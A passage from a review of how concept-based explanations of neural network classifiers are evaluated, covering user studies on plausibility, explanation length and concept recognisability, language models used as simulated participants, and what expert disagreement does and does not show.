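People judge an explanation's plausibility from what they know about the subject, and most know nothing about the network. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' examples, an existing method explained the class "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, a list few people would object to. However, when the researchers trained simple classifiers on a network's activations, all five concepts were harder to detect than the bathroom itself. On a scale where higher is easier, bathrooms scored 43, toilets 40 and screen doors 10. Across the whole collection, the median was 7.6 for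 concepts and 37.5 for types of scene.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising things that are harder to recognise than a bathroom. This is a good reason for doubt but not proof, because a network could combine weak signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into strong evidence for a bathroom.

People may not judge a network less favourably even when an explanation shows that it relies on the wrong thing. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that decided whether people near railway tracks were in danger. They explained each decision with five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If the person was equally close to the tracks in all five, the AI was using distance, and if all five had the same scenery, it was using the background, which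 has nothing to do with danger. The instructions warned that too much similarity might mean the AI would fail on other images.

Participants rated the AI 60.1 out of 100 when it kept to the same distance and 48.5 when the distance varied. They rated it 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when the background varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred the background to vary, while 14 preferred it to stay the same. When the distance varied, participants on average gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, so they were rewarding the AI for using the background instead of the danger.

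Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered the easier question of whether each feature matters to danger, instead of whether the AI was right to use it. The participants were novices who had to compare whole scenes. Earlier studies found that people were better at noticing an irrelevant feature when the explanation isolated it, as with a watermark.

A user study can give good results for an explanation that is wrong about the network. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of such studies, recommends checking that an explanation is faithful to the network before recruiting participants. Most of the experiments it covers did not check this thoroughly, so they may have measured only a placebo effect.

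### How many concepts people can use

The usual argument for short explanations comes from research on memory. Miller's "seven" is roughly how many items, such as digits, people can repeat after hearing them once. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the number is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Both figures are for recalling things no longer in view, whereas an explanation usually stays on the screen for people to reread. But adding up weighted concepts takes more effort than remembering them. We can't work out from either number how long an explanation should be, although Kondapaneni and colleagues cited Miller's when they settled on ten attribution maps.

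Ramaswamy and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of concepts in an explanation. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to use explanations of a scene classifier. Each participant saw ten photographs and ticked which concepts on a list were present in each. The interface used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and the participant then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts in total for the four scenes. A fourth group had ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

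| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts present that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People with longer lists missed more concepts, perhaps because they hurried. The median time per concept fell from 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.4 with 32. But people predicted the network's output about equally well with any of the lists, and only slightly better than people who had seen examples alone (guessing would be right 25% of the time).

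These predictions don't show how well people can reason with 32 concepts. For the groups with concepts, the interface calculated each scene's score from people's ticks, and Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the highest-scoring scene as the prediction. They also chose only photographs for which correct ticks would give the right answer. The accuracy therefore depends on how often ticking mistakes led to a wrong answer, and a single mistake probably matters less on a longer list.

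The limit of 32 concepts comes from a separate question about preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network, and chose the length they liked best. Eight concepts got 28% of the choices, sixteen got 33%, thirty-two got 21% and sixty-four got 6%. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay below about 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds that some methods use. But at most 12% of participants chose four concepts and 60% chose sixteen or more, so most were willing to read a longer list if it was more accurate. The participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults might accept even longer explanations.

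### When more information helps

Furby and colleagues applied this finding by putting their concepts in a scrollable list, so that people didn't see them all at once. They also tested whether people make better decisions when an explanation includes more. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Some saw only the advice, and others also saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards. Some of those who saw concepts could also change them with sliders, and some of the people with sliders also saw attribution maps.

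With an accurate model, people chose the best move 84.6% of the time when they saw only the advice and 91.0% when they also saw the concepts. Adding sliders and maps did not help further, and averages were between 83% and 87%. With a less accurate model, people did best with the fullest explanation. They chose the best move 78.1% of the time with advice alone and 81.4% with concepts. When they also had sliders and maps, the figure was 83.5% for those who left the sliders alone and 86.6% for those who used them. Extra detail may help people most when they have to notice that a model is wrong.

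The statistical evidence is weak. The benefit of seeing concepts was only just significant (one-tailed p = 0.042), and this was one of many comparisons. Furby and colleagues conclude in their summary that accuracy did not rise significantly, although people agreed with the model more often.

The doctors were also right more often when they had maps as well as concepts and sliders (81.7% of the time compared with 75.0%), though with so few participants this could be chance (p = 0.09). Those with maps rated their understanding of the explanations higher, at an average of 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.3.

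These additions gave people a different kind of information, not just more concepts. A list of five concepts with a map for each may be easier to use than five names alone or a list of thirty. CRAFT's sub-concepts also suggest this, since they made the explanation longer but helped non-experts tell concepts apart.

### Making broad concepts readable

MCD's broad concepts are hard for people to recognise. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues attribute this partly to how MCD divides up a photograph (*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, 2025). The regions follow the coarse grid of the network's last activations, so they are blocky and may include half a tyre and some of the road. The concepts for a single class also tend to look alike.

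Their method, HU-MCD, starts instead with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that divides photographs into objects and parts. SAM learned from outlines drawn by people, so its segments usually correspond to things people can name. For each class, HU-MCD applies SAM to 400 photographs and keeps the finest division into segments that each cover at least 1% of the image.

HU-MCD next finds how the network represents each segment. To avoid ACE's grey filling, it sends the whole photograph through the network's first layer together with a mask that marks the segment. After that layer, it discards activations that depend only on pixels outside the mask. Because the first layer receives the whole photograph, a narrow strip around the segment still has some influence, which preserves the outline of small parts such as tyres. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the photograph, HU-MCD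 shrinks it slightly, so that a mask of the background doesn't reveal the shape of the object in front.

HU-MCD then groups the segments and scores the concepts as MCD does, but sets the number of groups to the average number of segments per photograph. According to the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, this gave 11 to 20 groups per class, which covered 65% to 79% of the squared weights. HU-MCD's explanations are therefore more complete but longer than MCD's, which usually have about five concepts per class.

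To test whether people understood the concepts, Grobrügge and colleagues recruited 41 participants online. Each answered 15 questions, covering ACE, MCD and HU-MCD for five classes. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten typical examples. Participants chose the concept the region belonged to, and could pick up to three if unsure, or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described each in one or two words. The researchers compared the descriptions using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings.

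| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts people recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts people recognised and described uniquely | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD did best on every measure, and all of its advantages were statistically significant. The MCD results show that people can name a concept without understanding it. They recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched only 31% of regions correctly, because they often gave several concepts the same description. For example, they might describe three of the concepts for a police van as "van" and be unable to tell them apart.

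The comparison leaves out ICE, which might have been a stronger competitor, since it scored 74% in a similar test by Zhang and colleagues with different photographs and participants. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which they give as the rate for guessing. This exclusion probably raised all the averages.

SAM divides the photograph without any information from the network being explained, so a concept can be easy to recognise because of how SAM drew the outline. If a classifier relied on the boundary between a bird and the sky, segments of birds and sky would hide that. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore also tested faithfulness by deleting and inserting concepts. HU-MCD did better than the other two methods at deletion and at least as well as MCD at insertion. In Kumar and Ahuja's later comparison, however, HU-MCD's advantage over MCD held only for short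 explanations.

One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands. People can easily name this concept and agree on it, but hands are not part of a frog. If the network does rely on hands, perhaps because people often hold frogs up for the camera, this concept is the most useful part of the explanation.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, repeated the matching test with 58 participants and a new method. ConEx gets the visual features of a class from a language model, then uses an image-segmentation model to keep those that often appear in photographs. People matched 72.1% of regions correctly with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD. The study did not include HU-MCD. ACE scored only 42.9% in the earlier study, so these percentages depend on the participants and the images.

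The reported significance tests are hard to reconcile with these results. The p-value is 0.028 for the 24-point gap between ACE and MCD, and 0.029 for the 12-point gap in Grobrügge and colleagues' smaller study. Most of the other p-values in the two papers are also nearly identical, although the averages and sample sizes differ. Someone should check these tests before relying on them.

In a separate survey, participants gave ConEx's concepts 8.5 out of 10 for how well they fit the class. The high rating is unsurprising because the concepts came from a language model's description of the class, and they would seem just as relevant if the network used none of them.

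### Predicting what the network will do

Grobrügge and colleagues call their matching score "prediction accuracy", but participants predicted which concept a region belonged to, not what the network would output. Two 2022 studies came closer to testing whether people understand a network's decisions. HIVE, by Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, found that people tended to trust visual explanations even when the network's prediction was wrong, and struggled to use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues based the other study on HIVE's design.

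In the other project, Colin, Fel and colleagues asked people to guess a network's predictions with and without explanations. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) describes the three situations the study covered: a biased network, a task that participants didn't know how to do, and a network that made mistakes on particular examples. The explanations were attribution maps, which helped much more in some situations than in others.

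A test like this has to separate what people learn about the network from what they already know about the subject. Someone who can recognise a waxwing will correctly predict the output of an accurate bird classifier without reading any explanation. The explanation is useful only if it also helps people predict when the network will be wrong.

### Language models as participants

Human studies are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the participants with language models. It tests explanations of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. The language model first reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class. It may then see some texts with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind them. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs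 for new texts, without explanations, since these would give away the answers. The score is the share it predicts correctly.

This approach allowed 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, compared with about $800 for Ramaswamy and colleagues' 125 participants. With GPT-4o-mini as the participant, non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Using individual neurons as concepts ranked fourth, and giving no explanation ranked fifth. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked last, so their explanations were worse than none. The poor performance of principal component analysis fits Zhang and colleagues' results with people and images.

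The best results often came from very large dictionaries, with up to 500 concepts for the whole classifier. But the language model received only the concepts above an importance threshold, so a large dictionary could still lead to a short explanation.

When the class names were visible in these tests, none of the explanations made a clear difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini inferred the person's profession without them. Poché and colleagues therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then clearly helped.

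Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiments with other language models and found that both versions of the test can mislead. With the class names visible, models that knew only the classifier's task and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the right answer would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a model must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little to these scores.

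The quality of the concepts hardly affected the score either. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder produced a concept for dentists described by words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against someone being a dentist, but the average score was 0.712 with both methods. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

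Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut, because an explanation can score well by revealing them. Poché and colleagues added an explanation that gives each class a single concept, its name, so the explanation of "Class_0" is just "surgeon". This revealed nothing about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every real method. They recommend including this explanation in future tests, along with more of the classifier's mistakes and tasks that language models can't easily solve by themselves.

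The models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to much stronger models. A stronger model might make better use of the explanations, but the task might also be even easier for it without them.

Even if the test were fixed, language models might not respond to explanations as people do. The ConSim paper acknowledges that there is no proof people would rank the methods in the same order as language models do. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues checked seven language models against an earlier human study, which compared two ways of explaining decisions about alcohol limits and chemical safety. The best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. They did best on questions about predicting the system's output and worst on those about confidence. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters matched the human results better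 than the one with 70 billion, so a larger model isn't always closer to people. The human study may have been in the models' training data, and its explanations weren't lists of concepts.

A language model can match people's answers without reaching them in the same way. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) treats these as separate questions. The difference matters especially for conciseness. The prompts in ConSim averaged about 2,000 tokens, which a language model can process without getting tired or bored, so it is a poor stand-in for finding out how many concepts a person can follow.

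### When experts disagree with an explanation

Suppose an ornithologist reads that a network identified a waxwing by its crest and some berries, and objects that berries are not part of the bird. The explanation is wrong if the network ignores berries, but correct if the network gives them 2 points, as the toy classifier does. In that case the network is using a cue that the expert wouldn't. The ornithologist would object either way, so we can't judge from the objection whether the explanation is correct.

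To test whether the network relies on berries to identify a waxwing, someone could photograph the same bird without berries, or erase the berry concept from the network's activations, and check whether the waxwing score falls. If it does, the network relies on berries. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong, unless the network represents berries in more than one place and the test erased only one of them.

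Agreement is just as ambiguous. If a network recognises waxwings by the snow around them, an ornithologist will approve of a faulty explanation that attributes the decision to the crest. Relying on expert approval would favour that explanation over a correct one based on the snow.

Disagreement is easier to interpret in a concept bottleneck model because the output depends only on the concept scores. When the doctors in Furby and colleagues' study changed concept scores, the scores stayed at least as accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. The doctors were often right about what the image showed, so the model probably weighted the concepts differently than they did. The explanation accurately described how the model used its concepts and revealed a real difference between the model and the experts.

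The experts' list may also be incomplete. *Concept frustration* (2026) divides the concepts behind a task into those people already know and those they don't. If a bottleneck model limited to the known concepts is much less accurate than an ordinary network, the ordinary network may be using something missing from the list, or the bottleneck model may be detecting the listed concepts badly.

Experts may not agree with each other either. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the concepts people identified in the same kind of material varied widely, and worked less well as inputs to a model than the concepts the model identified itself. A comparison with one expert or one field guide should therefore include a measure of how much experts differ. If two ornithologists choose the same features for only 60% of birds, an explanation that matches one of them for 60% of birds agrees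 with that ornithologist as often as the other does.
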